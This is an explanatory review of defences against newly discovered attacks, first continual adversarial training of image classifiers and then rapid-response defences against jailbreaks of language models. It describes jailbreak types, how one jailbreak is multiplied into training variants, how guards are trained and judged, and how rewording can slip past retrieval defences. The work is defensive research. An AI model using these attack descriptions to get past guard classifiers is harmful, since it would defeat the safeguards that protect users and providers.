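The penalised method with sampled attacks came within 2.5 points of the best union accuracy in less than half the time. But fine-tuning on the worst attack without a penalty took almost the same total time as the penalised method and had slightly higher union accuracy, 36.02% against 34.92%. The results have no error bars, so a difference of about one point may not mean much, but they don't show that the penalty is needed for good protection against the worst attack.

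The penalised method's advantages over worst-attack fine-tuning were higher clean accuracy and shorter updates. Its clean accuracy ended about four points higher, although still 3.55 points below that of the original, unpenalised classifier. Worst-attack updates got slower as attacks accumulated, from 4.00 hours to 5.62 and then 8.45, while penalised updates stayed at about three hours, with the last taking 3.35. The developer can do the long initial training before release, so only the update counts towards recovery time.

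More fine-tuning narrowed the remaining gap. With 25 passes per update instead of ten, the penalised method reached 36.83% union accuracy, and its last update took 7.78 hours. Applying the penalty one layer earlier in the network, with a higher λ, gave 37.15% after ten passes, but clean accuracy was 83.94%, so this version lost the method's main advantage over worst-attack fine-tuning.

The total hours are less certain than the accuracies because the main results and an appendix give different training times. The main results list 17.17 hours for initial training with the penalty and 8.68 without it. The appendix lists 11.15 hours for the penalised training, with identical accuracies, and 55.54 hours instead of 61.09 for training from scratch on the worst attack. With the appendix's shorter initial training, the penalised method would have taken 20.84 hours in total. On either set of figures,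 it took less than half as long as training from scratch.

In a talk at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Dai and colleagues said their method was more than three times as fast as training from scratch at each step. This is consistent with its speed relative to the fastest from-scratch method, which trains each batch on a random known attack. For two known attacks, that method took 10.92 hours, while the penalised update took 3.47 hours. The penalised update saves much more time per step compared with the worst-attack method.

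### How close this comes to the goal

Continual adaptive robustness sets a small limit on loss in normal times and a larger one just after a new attack is discovered. When the developer discovers StAdv, the unpenalised classifier gets at most 2.08% of pictures right under both known attacks, so the larger limit would have to allow a loss of about 98%. The penalised classifier's loss at that moment is between 52% and 69%. The penalty therefore substantially reduces loss before the first update is ready.

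The penalised update with sampled attacks raised accuracy under StAdv to 65.14%, but it cut accuracy under ℓ∞-bounded noise from 34.00% to 15.36%. The training did nothing to prevent this drop because the developer didn't yet know about that attack. When the developer then discovered ℓ∞-bounded noise, the loss over known attacks jumped to about 85%.

The loss in normal times also grew as attacks accumulated. Union accuracy over the known attacks was 69.84% at release, then 55.83%, 35.68% and 34.92% after the three updates. A developer using this method would have to accept a loss of about 65% in normal times, far above the 5% in the earlier example.

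The initial training also produces most of the final accuracy. The penalised classifier already had 31.27% union accuracy over all four attacks after training on only one of them. Three updates and almost ten hours of further training raised union accuracy by less than four points and average accuracy by less than five.

### Random noise as a cheaper penalty

Searching for the change that moves the logits furthest takes time, so Dai and colleagues also tried measuring how far random noise added to the picture moves them. With uniform random noise, union accuracy over twelve attacks rose from 0.10% to 6.23% in the initial training, slightly more than with the searched penalty at λ = 0.5. But accuracy under ℓ2-bounded noise, the attack the classifier had trained on, fell from 70.02% to 66.66%, while the searched penalty left it unchanged.

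The random-noise shortcut also failed during updates. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers on ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten categories, for 144 pairings of an old attack with a new one. They started from classifiers trained without a penalty, so the comparison isolated the penalty's effect during fine-tuning. The searched penalty raised union accuracy in most pairings, by 8.66 points in one case, but somewhat reduced clean accuracy. The random-noise penalty lowered union accuracy in many pairings. Dai and colleagues suggest that it generally trades away accuracy on the attacks used in training. That loss is tolerable before release, when the aim is some protection against unknown attacks, but during an update the developer most needs to stop the attacks used in training.

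### Other pictures and another order of attacks

The CIFAR-10 results don't carry over well to CIFAR-100. Dai and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette. They also introduced the attacks in a second order on all three datasets, starting with ℓ∞-bounded noise and ending with ℓ2-bounded noise. The table gives final union accuracy over the four attacks, with ten passes for each update.

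| Pictures and first attack | Sampled attack, no penalty | Sampled attack, with penalty | Worst attack, no penalty | From scratch, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 29.44% | 34.92% | 36.02% | 37.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 37.23% | 38.24% | 41.48% | 37.44% |
| ImageNette, ℓ2 | 36.31% | 42.62% | 41.40% | 55.31% |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 50.55% | 51.95% | 54.19% | 55.31% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 10.57% | 8.11% | 14.55% | 18.74% |
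| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 15.83% | 15.96% | 18.61% | 19.15% |

On CIFAR-100, the penalty lowered union accuracy in one attack order and barely changed it in the other. It also gave little early protection. After initial training on ℓ2-bounded noise, it raised accuracy under StAdv only from 4.21% to 6.16%. Dai and colleagues suggest that resisting several attacks at once is hard on CIFAR-100, where even clean accuracy is only 60% to 70%. On ImageNette, the penalty helped in both orders, but with ℓ2-bounded noise first, the result was still almost 13 points below training from scratch.

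Worst-attack fine-tuning without a penalty beat the penalised method in five of the six cases. The experiments didn't test worst-attack fine-tuning with the penalty, so it's unclear whether adding it would help.

The order of attacks often mattered more than the penalty. Every method that updated in stages did better when ℓ∞-bounded noise came first, and on CIFAR-10, with that order, worst-attack fine-tuning beat training from scratch by four points. A developer can't control which attack is discovered next, but one who already knows several could gain a lot by choosing the right one for the initial training. Dai and colleagues leave open how to make that choice and whether fine-tuning or training from scratch is generally better.

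Later work treats continual robust training as an established option. *Learning to Verify* (2026), a paper on detecting altered pictures, cites it as a way to handle attackers who change their methods without repeatedly rebuilding the model. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) combines several specialised defences to reduce forgetting. *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the defender has plenty of attacked pictures to learn from.

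## How is a language model protected after a new jailbreak is seen?

A language model's provider may have only one successful jailbreak prompt to learn from. In November 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed rapid response, which uses another language model to turn that prompt into a large training set.

The provider first finds a harmful answer that has already reached a user and recovers the prompt that produced it. A language model then writes many variants of the prompt, a step called proliferation. The provider trains or adjusts a defence on the variants and harmless prompts, checks how much harmless traffic the new version blocks, and deploys it.

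### Turning one jailbreak into a thousand

Peng and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to imitate the observed jailbreaks with different harmful goals. They made 1,000 attempts for each attack type, spread evenly over many goals. Each attempt used only one observed jailbreak, because they assumed a provider couldn't tell which jailbreaks belonged to the same type.

Varying the crime requested in a jailbreak prompt can help a classifier learn to recognise the jailbreak instead of the topic. If the only example is a role-play prompt about identity theft, the classifier could fit it by blocking anything about identity theft. Across a thousand variants about different crimes, the role-play is the main thing the harmful examples have in common.

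The variants were often faulty. In one case the goal was a bomb made from household items, but the model wrote a request for an emergency warning device. The pipeline had no reported step for removing this harmless request, so it could enter the training set labelled as a jailbreak. A variant of a cipher attack was an encoded question much vaguer than the goal.

### Five ways to use the variants

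Peng and colleagues compared five defences built from the same observed jailbreaks and their variants. The simplest is a filter made of regular expressions, which are formal descriptions of patterns in text. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write an expression for each jailbreak and variant. A program checked that each expression matched its jailbreak and none of a fixed set of harmless prompts. If an expression failed, Claude tried again, up to five tries in total. The filter blocks any prompt that matches at least one expression.

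Another defence fine-tunes the guard classifier. The training set held 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks and variants and an equal number of harmless prompts, and the guard made one pass through it. Training adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The guard gives each prompt a score s(x) for how harmful it appears and blocks the prompt if the score is above a threshold τ. After training, the scores shift, so Peng and colleagues reset the threshold to satisfy

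$$\frac{\text{number of harmless prompts with } s_{\text{new}}(x) > \tau}{\text{number of harmless prompts}} = r_{\text{old}}$$

where r_old is the refusal rate before training. For example, if the old guard blocked 20 of 2,000 harmless prompts, the new threshold goes just below the 20th-highest score that the new guard gives to those prompts. Any improvement in stopping jailbreaks then has to come from better scores, because the provider hasn't simply made the guard stricter. Peng and colleagues set the threshold on the training prompts, however, and a guard usually scores familiar prompts more accurately than new ones. This may be why refusals on new harmless prompts still rose slightly.

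A cheaper classifier works on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that similar texts get similar lists. If e(x) is the embedding of prompt x, logistic regression estimates the probability that x is a jailbreak as

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot e(x)+b)}}$$

and training only has to find the weights w and the constant b. Each harmless prompt counted five times as much as each jailbreak in training, which discourages false alarms.

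The remaining two defences require no training. The first finds the five stored jailbreaks or variants whose embeddings are most similar to the new prompt's and adds them to the guard's prompt as examples. The second adds a defensive suffix to the user's prompt before it reaches the language model, using the suffix written for the most similar known attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a suffix for each jailbreak and variant, again with up to five tries to find wording that stopped the jailbreak without causing a refusal of a harmless prompt.

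### The benchmark

Peng and colleagues built RapidResponseBench to compare the defences. It uses the six attack types described earlier. The defender sees one version of each attack, and an altered version appears only in testing.

| Attack type | Change in the altered version |
|---|---|
| Automated rewriting of a refused prompt | Some words translated, misspelt or scrambled |
| Harmful request hidden in a harmless-looking task | A different kind of task |
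| Request for a warning instead of a refusal | An additional instruction |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | More examples |
| Gradual approach over several turns | The user's messages encoded |
| Cipher | A different code |

These changes differ a lot in size. A longer many-shot prompt still looks like the one the defender saw, while a message in a different code may have no characters in common with the original.

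Peng and colleagues drew three separate sets of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. One set was for the defender's examples, one for the test on seen versions of the jailbreaks and one for the test on altered versions, so no request appeared in both training and testing. The target models were GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, each behind the guard Llama-Guard-2, which has eight billion parameters. Many-shot jailbreaking never worked on GPT-4o, so Peng and colleagues left out that combination. They measured each defence after giving it between one and 25 successful examples of each type of jailbreak.

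### What happened after one example

With one example of each jailbreak type, the fine-tuned guard cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the seen versions and by 93.6% on the altered ones, averaged over the target models. It did best of the five defences on both tests and added the fewest refusals of harmless prompts.

The text-pattern filter also did well on the seen versions, cutting attack success more than 15-fold after one example, but it fell much further behind the fine-tuned guard on the altered versions. Many jailbreaks reuse the same wording around different requests, and a regular expression can match that wording exactly. For example, an expression that matches any prompt asking the model to complete a table will catch every jailbreak hidden in a table, whatever the topic, but miss the same trick in a paragraph. The embedding classifier also lost much of its effect on the altered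 versions, while the guard with retrieved examples lost less. The defensive suffix sometimes did better on altered attacks than on seen ones, perhaps because a reminder to consider the request carefully doesn't depend on the attacker's wording.

Most of the fine-tuned guard's success depended on the variants. When Peng and colleagues trained it on the single observed example of each type, 12% of attacks succeeded across both tests combined. With 1,000 attempts at generating variants per type, about 1.3% did. They repeated examples to make both training sets the same size, so the difference comes from the variety of the examples. Variants roughly halved the attack success rate for the text-pattern filter and the embedding classifier. They hardly helped the defensive suffix, which, without variants, had outperformed both the fine-tuned guard and the text-pattern filter.

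The number of variants mattered more than the quality of the model that wrote them. Peng and colleagues tried models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Moving from the weakest to the strongest cut the success rate of attacks on the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, but the other defences gained little, and a stronger model didn't always give a better result. They suggest that a model's willingness to write jailbreaks and the diversity of what it writes may matter in addition to its general ability.

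If the two tests counted equally and started from similar attack success rates, a final average of 1.3% implies a starting rate of about 38%. The fine-tuned guard would have let through about 0.15% of attacks on the seen versions and 2.4% on the altered ones. Each test had about 1,700 attacks, from six attack types, 100 requests and three target models, less the excluded combination. On this estimate, only two or three attacks on the seen versions still worked, so one more or one fewer would change the reported 240-fold reduction considerably. The result for the altered versions is more stable because it is based on about 40 successful attacks.

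A guard that starts out weak against an attack also has more room to improve. In the *AdaptiveGuard* test described earlier, LlamaGuard stopped only 12% of harmful prompts written in a simple encoding. A guard already trained on encoded text would gain less from seeing one encoded jailbreak.

### No attacker answered the fix

Peng and colleagues wrote a fixed set of altered versions in advance, each with a single planned change to a known attack. A real attacker could try dozens of changes against the updated guard and keep whichever worked. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), who built *JailbreakBench*, a public test suite for jailbreaks and defences, warn that attacks not tailored to a particular defence give only a lower bound on its worst-case attack success rate. The 93.6% reduction is therefore good evidence that the guard learned more than the exact prompts it saw, but it doesn't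 measure how the guard would do against an attacker who adapts to it.

The altered versions also reflect their designers' guesses about what an attacker would do next. These were sensible, since misspelling words and switching codes are obvious ways to avoid a filter. But six guesses, one for each type, are a small sample of the possible changes, and averaging them gives a slight change as much weight as a drastic one.

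### An automated judge counted the successes

Peng and colleagues used an automated judge instead of having people read every answer. They took it from JailbreakBench, where it is Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt. Chao and colleagues had tested this judge on 300 prompts and answers labelled by three experts, and it agreed with the majority of the experts on 90.7%. It wrongly counted 11.6% of the unsuccessful or harmless cases as jailbreaks and missed 5.5% of the real ones. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time, so no judge could have scored much higher. This judge was the best of the six compared, and simple matching of refusal phrases agreed with the experts on only 56%.

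The JailbreakBench judging prompt performed worse in a later comparison. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judging methods on two collections with human labels. On one of the collections, the prompt had the lowest F1 score, a measure that reflects both missed jailbreaks and false alarms. Mu ran the prompt on a newer Qwen model instead of Llama-3-70B, so the result applies more to the prompt than to the exact judge Peng and colleagues used.

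The other collection contained 330 answers that weren't refusals, and people had labelled 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. Mu's percentages imply that the judge counted 85 successes, was wrong about 30 of them, and missed 18 real ones. The attack success rate would have been 26% by the judge's count and 22% by the human labels. More than a third of the claimed successes were false, but the total was only slightly too high because the missed successes partly offset the false ones.

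A judge's errors may not cancel out when two models are compared. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a jailbreak worked on Claude Haiku 24% of the time and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40% of the time, according to a rule-based judge. When ChatGPT judged the attacks instead, the rates were 64% and 36%, which made Haiku appear more vulnerable than Sonnet.

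Judging errors are less of a problem for Rapid response than for most jailbreak research. The same judge scored the attacks before and after each fix, and an attack that the guard blocks has failed regardless of how the judge would have scored an answer. Judging errors could overturn a reduction of more than 90% only if they were much more common among the attacks that still get through. But they could easily change the count of those few attacks, and therefore the ranking of two defences that both work well.

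### The harmless test was an easy one

Peng and colleagues measured false alarms on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT from which automated tools had filtered inappropriate content. The harmless prompts in the training set also came from WildChat. Llama-Guard-2 had probably never trained on it, so fine-tuning taught the guard to recognize ordinary WildChat prompts as well as jailbreaks. They acknowledge that this partly explains why refusals rose so little. A provider whose users write differently might see more false alarms.

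The guard could also learn to detect unusual forms instead of harm, because nearly all the harmful training examples had an unusual form, such as a cipher or an elaborate role-play, while the harmless ones were everyday requests. It would then block a student who asked for help decoding a harmless message, and a test on ordinary conversations would contain too few such requests to show the problem.

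In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues paired each of their 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, which makes a harder test possible. For example, one harmful request is for a business plan for a fake charity, and its partner asks about businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. A guard that has learned only to recognise a topic will fail on these pairs. Disguising the harmless requests, such as with a cipher, would test whether the guard has learned only to recognise the disguise.

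### Better training data and newer models

Later versions of the pipeline address some of these weaknesses. Ming and colleagues turn their 30 or more examples of a new technique into about 4,000 training items, half harmful and half harmless, and apply the technique to both halves. If the jailbreak rewrites requests in classical Chinese, the training set also contains harmless requests in classical Chinese, so the guard can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones by their form alone. Between 20% and 30% of the harmless items are deliberately close to harmful ones.

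Their system also checks the variants before training. A language model compares each label with the content, using instructions written for the particular technique, and sends failures back for another attempt. This check should catch a case like the harmless warning device. Another check ensures that the technique appears with all ten of the system's categories of harm, which serves the same purpose as spreading variants over many goals in the 2024 pipeline. The system starts from thirty examples and a written description, while Peng and colleagues started from a single prompt, so the two systems address somewhat different problems.

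The 2024 results come from models of that time. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the pipeline with newer models in *Rapid Poison*, a study of how attackers could manipulate the training loop. They used Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, as the guard, and Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models to write the variants. They report that GPT and Claude models refused to write them. They used 300 observed jailbreaks for each of three attack types and trained the guard until it correctly classified at least 90% of held-out examples of each type. This confirms that the procedure still works with newer components. It doesn't replicate the headline result, because training on 300 examples can't show what a guard learns from one, and 90% was the threshold for stopping training, not a measure of the guard's best performance.

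### Retrieving safety examples when the model answers

*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that adds examples to the language model's prompt instead of retraining the model. The system starts with a store of 50,000 plainly worded harmful requests, each paired with a safe reply. When someone identifies a new jailbreak, the provider applies it to a batch of harmful requests and adds the results, with refusals, to the store. When a user sends a prompt, the system finds the stored prompts with the most similar embeddings, usually four, and puts them and their refusals before the user's prompt as examples of how to refuse this kind of request.

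This method resembles the example retrieval in RapidResponseBench, except that it gives the examples to the model that writes the answer instead of to the guard. A fix takes effect as soon as the provider adds it to the store, and the same store can serve several models.

Chen and colleagues tested three types of attack. Two came from RapidResponseBench, and the third translates the harmful request into Marathi. For two of the three types, once the store contained 8 to 16 examples of the type, nearly all the retrieved examples matched the attack, even when the store held 50,000 other prompts. To measure protection, they added 100 examples of each type. The table gives attack success rates averaged over Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with two older defences for comparison. One adds a fixed reminder to behave responsibly, and the other adds the same few refusals to every prompt.

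| Attack type | No defence | Fixed reminder | Fixed examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 13.3% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Request for a warning instead of a refusal | 53.4% | 39.5% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Harmless-looking task | 58.3% | 30.0% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

Retrieved examples were clearly better than fixed ones, so the gain comes from matching the example to the attack. But the protection was uneven, and for the attack that requests a warning, the rate on Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 42.9% to 32.6%. A model given four examples of refusals to almost the same prompt can still comply, whereas a guard that recognises the attack stops it before the model answers.

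Chen and colleagues say their method is more robust than rapid response because it also covers common attacks, but they didn't compare the two directly. They also describe rapid response as repeated fine-tuning of the language model, although none of the 2024 defences retrained the model. The published results don't show which approach is better, because Chen and colleagues used different target models, no guard, a different judge and 100 examples, while Peng and colleagues used as few as one example. Chen and colleagues also report no results on altered versions of the attacks.

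Retrieval also adds running time to every prompt and requires more memory. On a set of multiple-choice questions, total running time rose from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds. Retrieval accounted for 13.3 seconds of the increase, and the longer prompts accounted for the rest. Memory use nearly doubled, from 30.3 to 59.5 gigabytes, mostly because of the embedding model. Chen and colleagues call the overhead manageable, and the extra memory would be a smaller share of the total for a much larger language model. Average scores on tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge changed little or improved. Those tests contain few requests that resemble anything in the store, so they barely measure whether four refusals in the prompt make a model refuse harmless questions on sensitive topics.

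A defence that looks for similar prompts might also fail if the attacker changes the wording. Chang and colleagues tested this on their own retrieval system. They used a language model to replace words with synonyms in 1,440 jailbreaks until each was too different from the stored prompts to trigger a match. The reworded jailbreaks succeeded 1.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the originals. Rewording probably damaged the jailbreaks as well as hiding them, and the system had other checks besides retrieval. The researchers reworded the prompts only to make them less similar, though, and an attacker would also discard versions that no longer worked.

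For some attacks, the provider may not need retrieval. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) places one fixed example of a refusal directly before the model's answer. Many-shot jailbreaking normally gets stronger as the attacker adds examples. On Qwen2.5-7B without the defence, the attack's success rate rose from 22.0% with 32 examples to 39.5% with 256, but with the fixed refusal it stayed roughly level over that range. A refusal just before the answer counteracts the long run of harmful examples better than one placed earlier. In the same experiments, success rates without an added defence varied widely between models. With 256 examples, the attack succeeded 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3, while on Llama-3.1-8B it reached 63.5% with only 64.

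## How long does a deployed model stay exposed?

A guard can learn a lot from one jailbreak, but somebody first has to notice that jailbreak, and the fix protects nobody until it is running. The window of vulnerability is the time from an attack's first working use until a fix is running everywhere the provider serves the model. In between, the provider has to discover the attack, confirm that it is a real failure, make training data, train the defence, test it, and release it to every copy of the model. If each d is the time one of these steps takes, the window is

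$$W = d_{\text{discover}} + d_{\text{confirm}} + d_{\text{data}} + d_{\text{train}} + d_{\text{test}} + d_{\text{release}}$$

In the earlier example of the warping attack, the model was exposed for 64 hours, from Wednesday at 14:00 to Saturday at 06:00. The developer didn't know about the attack for the first 44 hours, and the repair took the remaining 20. Halving the repair time would have shortened the exposure by only 16%.

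Most published times cover the middle of this sequence.

| Step | Image classifiers (Dai and colleagues) | RapidResponseBench (Peng and colleagues) | Sangfor's guard (Ming and colleagues) | Claude's classifiers in 2025 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Not timed | Not timed | Not timed | Not timed |
| Confirmation | Not timed | Not timed | About 2 hours | Not timed |
| Training data | Made during training | Not timed | About 8 hours, including checks | 30–40 minutes, together with training |
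| Training | 2–8 hours for the last update | Not timed | About 6 hours, or 14 with an extra stage | See above |
| Testing | Not timed | Not timed | Not listed separately | 1–2 hours |
| Release | Not timed | Not timed | Not timed | Days in some cases |

In the image experiments, the defender discovers each new attack as soon as the researchers introduce it, so training is the only delay. RapidResponseBench starts once the defender has a successful jailbreak, and it counts examples instead of hours. Outside the benchmark, Peng and colleagues suggest paying outsiders to report jailbreaks and monitoring live use. They expect this to work best if most people who find jailbreaks mean no harm and use methods similar to those of malicious attackers. They also say a provider needs agreed procedures and automated systems for testing and release before an attack arrives.

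### Three agents and a two-hour human step

The most detailed timings come from Sangfor, the Chinese company whose guard learns new jailbreaks from rewriting rules. Ming and colleagues report that since April 2026 the company has updated this guard mainly through a system of three automated agents.

Each round starts with Sangfor's security staff, who spend about two hours confirming a failure and preparing the description and examples. The first agent then takes about five hours to generate the training conversations. It uses language models from three developers, partly because a single model refuses too many of the writing tasks. The second agent spends about three hours checking and filtering the batch. It keeps every item the deployed guard gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some easier ones, which leaves 50% to 70% of the batch. The third agent trains a new guard in about six hours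 on eight H100 chips and decides whether it is ready for release.

These steps take 16 hours in total. Two of the six rounds that Ming and colleagues describe in detail needed another stage of training, which added about eight hours.

The same job took 40 to 90 hours per threat when done by hand. Staff labelled a new batch of examples, trained the guard and inspected its mistakes, usually several times. Ming and colleagues say the automated process takes roughly a fifth of the manual time. That matches the ratio of the fastest automated round to the slowest manual one, but the published ranges also allow a ratio of three-fifths (24 hours against 40). The researchers also say that a threat used to take between a few days and a couple of weeks. The saving in calendar time may be larger than the saving in hours, because agents work through the night and staff usually don't.

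From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over. The exception was an attack in a language with little available text. The models that write the training conversations are weak in such languages, and after two failed rounds the system handed the problem to staff. Before the system, staff could handle at most three or four new threats a month.

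### Starting again from the base model

In each round, the third agent trains a new guard from a base model, the general-purpose language model Qwen3-1.7B, instead of further training the guard in use. The training data contain everything kept from earlier rounds, apparently including the roughly 200,000 records used to train the first version, which preserves what earlier guards learned. Starting from the base model also makes a bad round easy to undo, because the company can return to the previous version and carry nothing over from the failed one.

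Unlike the image researchers, Sangfor can realistically start again because its guard is small and the base model is already trained on language. The training set also grows slowly. Each round adds 2,000 to 2,800 items, so fifteen rounds would enlarge a set of 200,000 by 15% to 21%.

The new guard then has to pass a release test based on the F1 score. If TP is the number of harmful conversations that the guard catches, FN the number it misses and FP the number of harmless conversations it blocks, the score is

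$$F_1 = 100 \times \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Let F_new be the score on the new threat, and let Δ be the largest fall in the score on any earlier threat, compared with the guard in use. The third agent follows this rule:

$$\text{next step} = \begin{cases} \text{generate new training data} & \text{if } F_{\text{new}} < 90 \\ \text{release} & \text{if } F_{\text{new}} \ge 95 \text{ and } \Delta \le 5 \\ \text{train further} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

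The further training uses reinforcement learning that penalises missed attacks more than false alarms. It raised the score on the new threat from 92.65 to 96.65 in the first round and from 93.46 to 98.44 in the fifth, so neither guard would have passed without it.

An attack can still work after the guard passes the test. A guard with no false alarms could miss 9.5% of attacks and still score 95. The limit on Δ also applies to each round separately, so a guard could lose a few points on an old threat in each of several rounds without failing.

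### Scores from version 0 to version 6

Sangfor deployed version 0 on 30 March 2026. The table gives F1 scores on six threats that got past the guard in live traffic. Three are jailbreak types that use classical Chinese, role-play or mathematical symbols. The other three are kinds of content the guard had never learned to block: false territorial claims, misinformation that could cause physical harm, and help with gambling.

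| Version | Threat added | Classical Chinese | Territorial claims | Physical harm | Gambling | Role-play | Mathematical symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 72.7 | 21.6 | 61.0 | 52.4 | 84.1 | 58.0 |
| 1 | Classical Chinese | 96.7 | 24.6 | 71.3 | 58.1 | 86.8 | 57.4 |
| 2 | Territorial claims | 96.1 | 99.0 | 70.0 | 55.5 | 84.8 | 62.9 |
| 3 | Physical harm | 95.6 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 60.0 | 87.1 | 64.7 |
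| 4 | Gambling | 95.2 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 98.6 | 87.3 | 66.6 |
| 5 | Role-play | 96.4 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.4 | 68.7 |
| 6 | Mathematical symbols | 96.2 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 97.0 |

In every column, the score on a threat stays fairly low until the round that adds it, then jumps. Five updates raised the score on mathematical symbols by less than 11 points, and the sixth raised it by 28. Fixing other threats gave little protection against one nobody had confirmed. After an update fixed a threat, the score on it stayed above 95. The average over six general safety tests rose slightly, from 85.3 for version 0 to 86.8 for version 6.

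A low F1 score can come from blocking harmless conversations as well as from missing attacks. On role-play, version 0 caught 97% of the attacks but also blocked 67% of the harmless conversations, so the repair mainly helped innocent users. On gambling, version 0 caught only 43% of the harmful requests, so the repair stopped requests that had been getting through.

Some of the high scores follow from the release procedure. A version is released only if it scores at least 95 on its new threat. The release test probably used the same test sets as the table, in which case every version was bound to score at least 95 on its own threat. Stronger evidence comes from attacks that Ming and colleagues reproduced from three published jailbreak methods, one for each jailbreak type. On these, version 6 scored 94.0, 97.1 and 92.4, compared with 74.8, 82.2 and 71.5 for version 0.

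### What the 16 hours leave out

Sangfor's clock starts when the staff take up a failure, so the 16 to 24 hours don't include the time it takes to notice one. For new jailbreaks, the company relies on customer feedback, its own testers, recent papers and security forums, because jailbreaks vary too much for reliable automatic detection. For new kinds of harmful content, the system also searches live traffic. It turns each conversation x into an embedding φ(x) and calculates the average distance to the ten most similar conversations in the training data:

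$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{x' \in N(x)} \big(1 - \cos(\varphi(x), \varphi(x'))\big)$$

Here N(x) is the set of those ten conversations. The system sets aside conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training data's scores, groups the similar ones, and alerts staff when a group reaches 30. On a busy service, 30 similar requests might arrive within minutes, but they would take 15 weeks if only one person were sending them, at two a week.

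A comparison with *AdaptiveGuard*, which also searches for unusual prompts, shows how much exposure time depends on detection. Ming and colleagues ran it on the same six threats, and its updates were sometimes faster than Sangfor's. But it never detected false territorial claims or physical-harm misinformation, so it never adapted to those two threats and their exposure windows never closed.

The published times also leave out the last steps. Confirmation, data generation, validation and training already add up to 16 hours, which leaves no time for release review or for installing the new guard on customers' systems. Ming and colleagues say the pace now depends on how fast new threats appear and get through release review, but they don't say how long the review takes.

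The system also handles only single requests and single exchanges, because nearly all of the traffic from Sangfor's customers takes that form. It doesn't cover jailbreaks that approach a forbidden topic over many turns. The evidence comes from Sangfor, which sells the guard. Two of the researchers work there, and the lead researcher did the work as an intern at the company. The researchers have released nine test sets, which let outsiders check the scores but not the reported hours.

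### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

In an experiment with prompts from earlier attack tests, described in its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic took 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it. Deploying the classifier could add delays, sometimes of days. If deployment takes two days, it accounts for about 95% of the repair time, so faster training would barely reduce the total.

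The response plan in the same report estimates longer times, but these have not been measured. Adjusting the classifiers can often take one to ten days, and an attack that exposes a fundamental weakness may require weeks or months of work on a new defence. The choice of response depends on how widely known the jailbreak is, how well it works, what the fix costs, and how much it would disrupt legitimate users.

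Anthropic predicts that its deployed model will be exposed on at most one day in every five to ten. If each public jailbreak took five days to patch, that prediction would allow for one every 50 days at the stricter end of the range and one every 25 days at the looser end. Anthropic considers any period when its output classifiers fail and harmful questions get answered to be similar to having a public jailbreak available, but worse.

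Later documents give more detail on how jailbreaks are found than on how long they take to fix. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a reward of up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, compared with $26,000 the year before, and an average of more than 100 participants a month. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement and attack a special copy of the model, where Anthropic can watch their attempts. The company can then train on these attempts, including successful attacks that no malicious user has found yet.

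The same report describes rapid response with the four factors from 2025 but gives no number of days. Before deploying a significant change to its classifiers, Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bounty to check that the new version is robust, and this step could lengthen the window. The company had given less priority to searching past conversations for jailbreaks, because it hadn't found the results useful enough to act on.

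That changed at least partly with Claude Fable 5, a model with strong cybersecurity skills released in June 2026. Anthropic lists offline monitoring among the model's cybersecurity safeguards. It also keeps customer data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says this allows the company to research and mitigate jailbreaks. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) explains that requests in an attack campaign may look harmless individually, and that their purpose may become clear only when someone connects them.

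Fable 5 also has a separate programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks. It pays nothing, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* describes it as unusually open. Anyone can take part without signing a confidentiality agreement, and researchers may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Sharing reports this way could help several providers discover a jailbreak sooner, whereas a confidential report helps only the provider that receives it.

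Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 to decide which jailbreak reports need attention first. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can find it. Staff can raise the score if no fix is likely soon. For the most severe jailbreaks, the company promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. These commitments set no deadline for finishing the work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports that the company found no evidence of a critical jailbreak.

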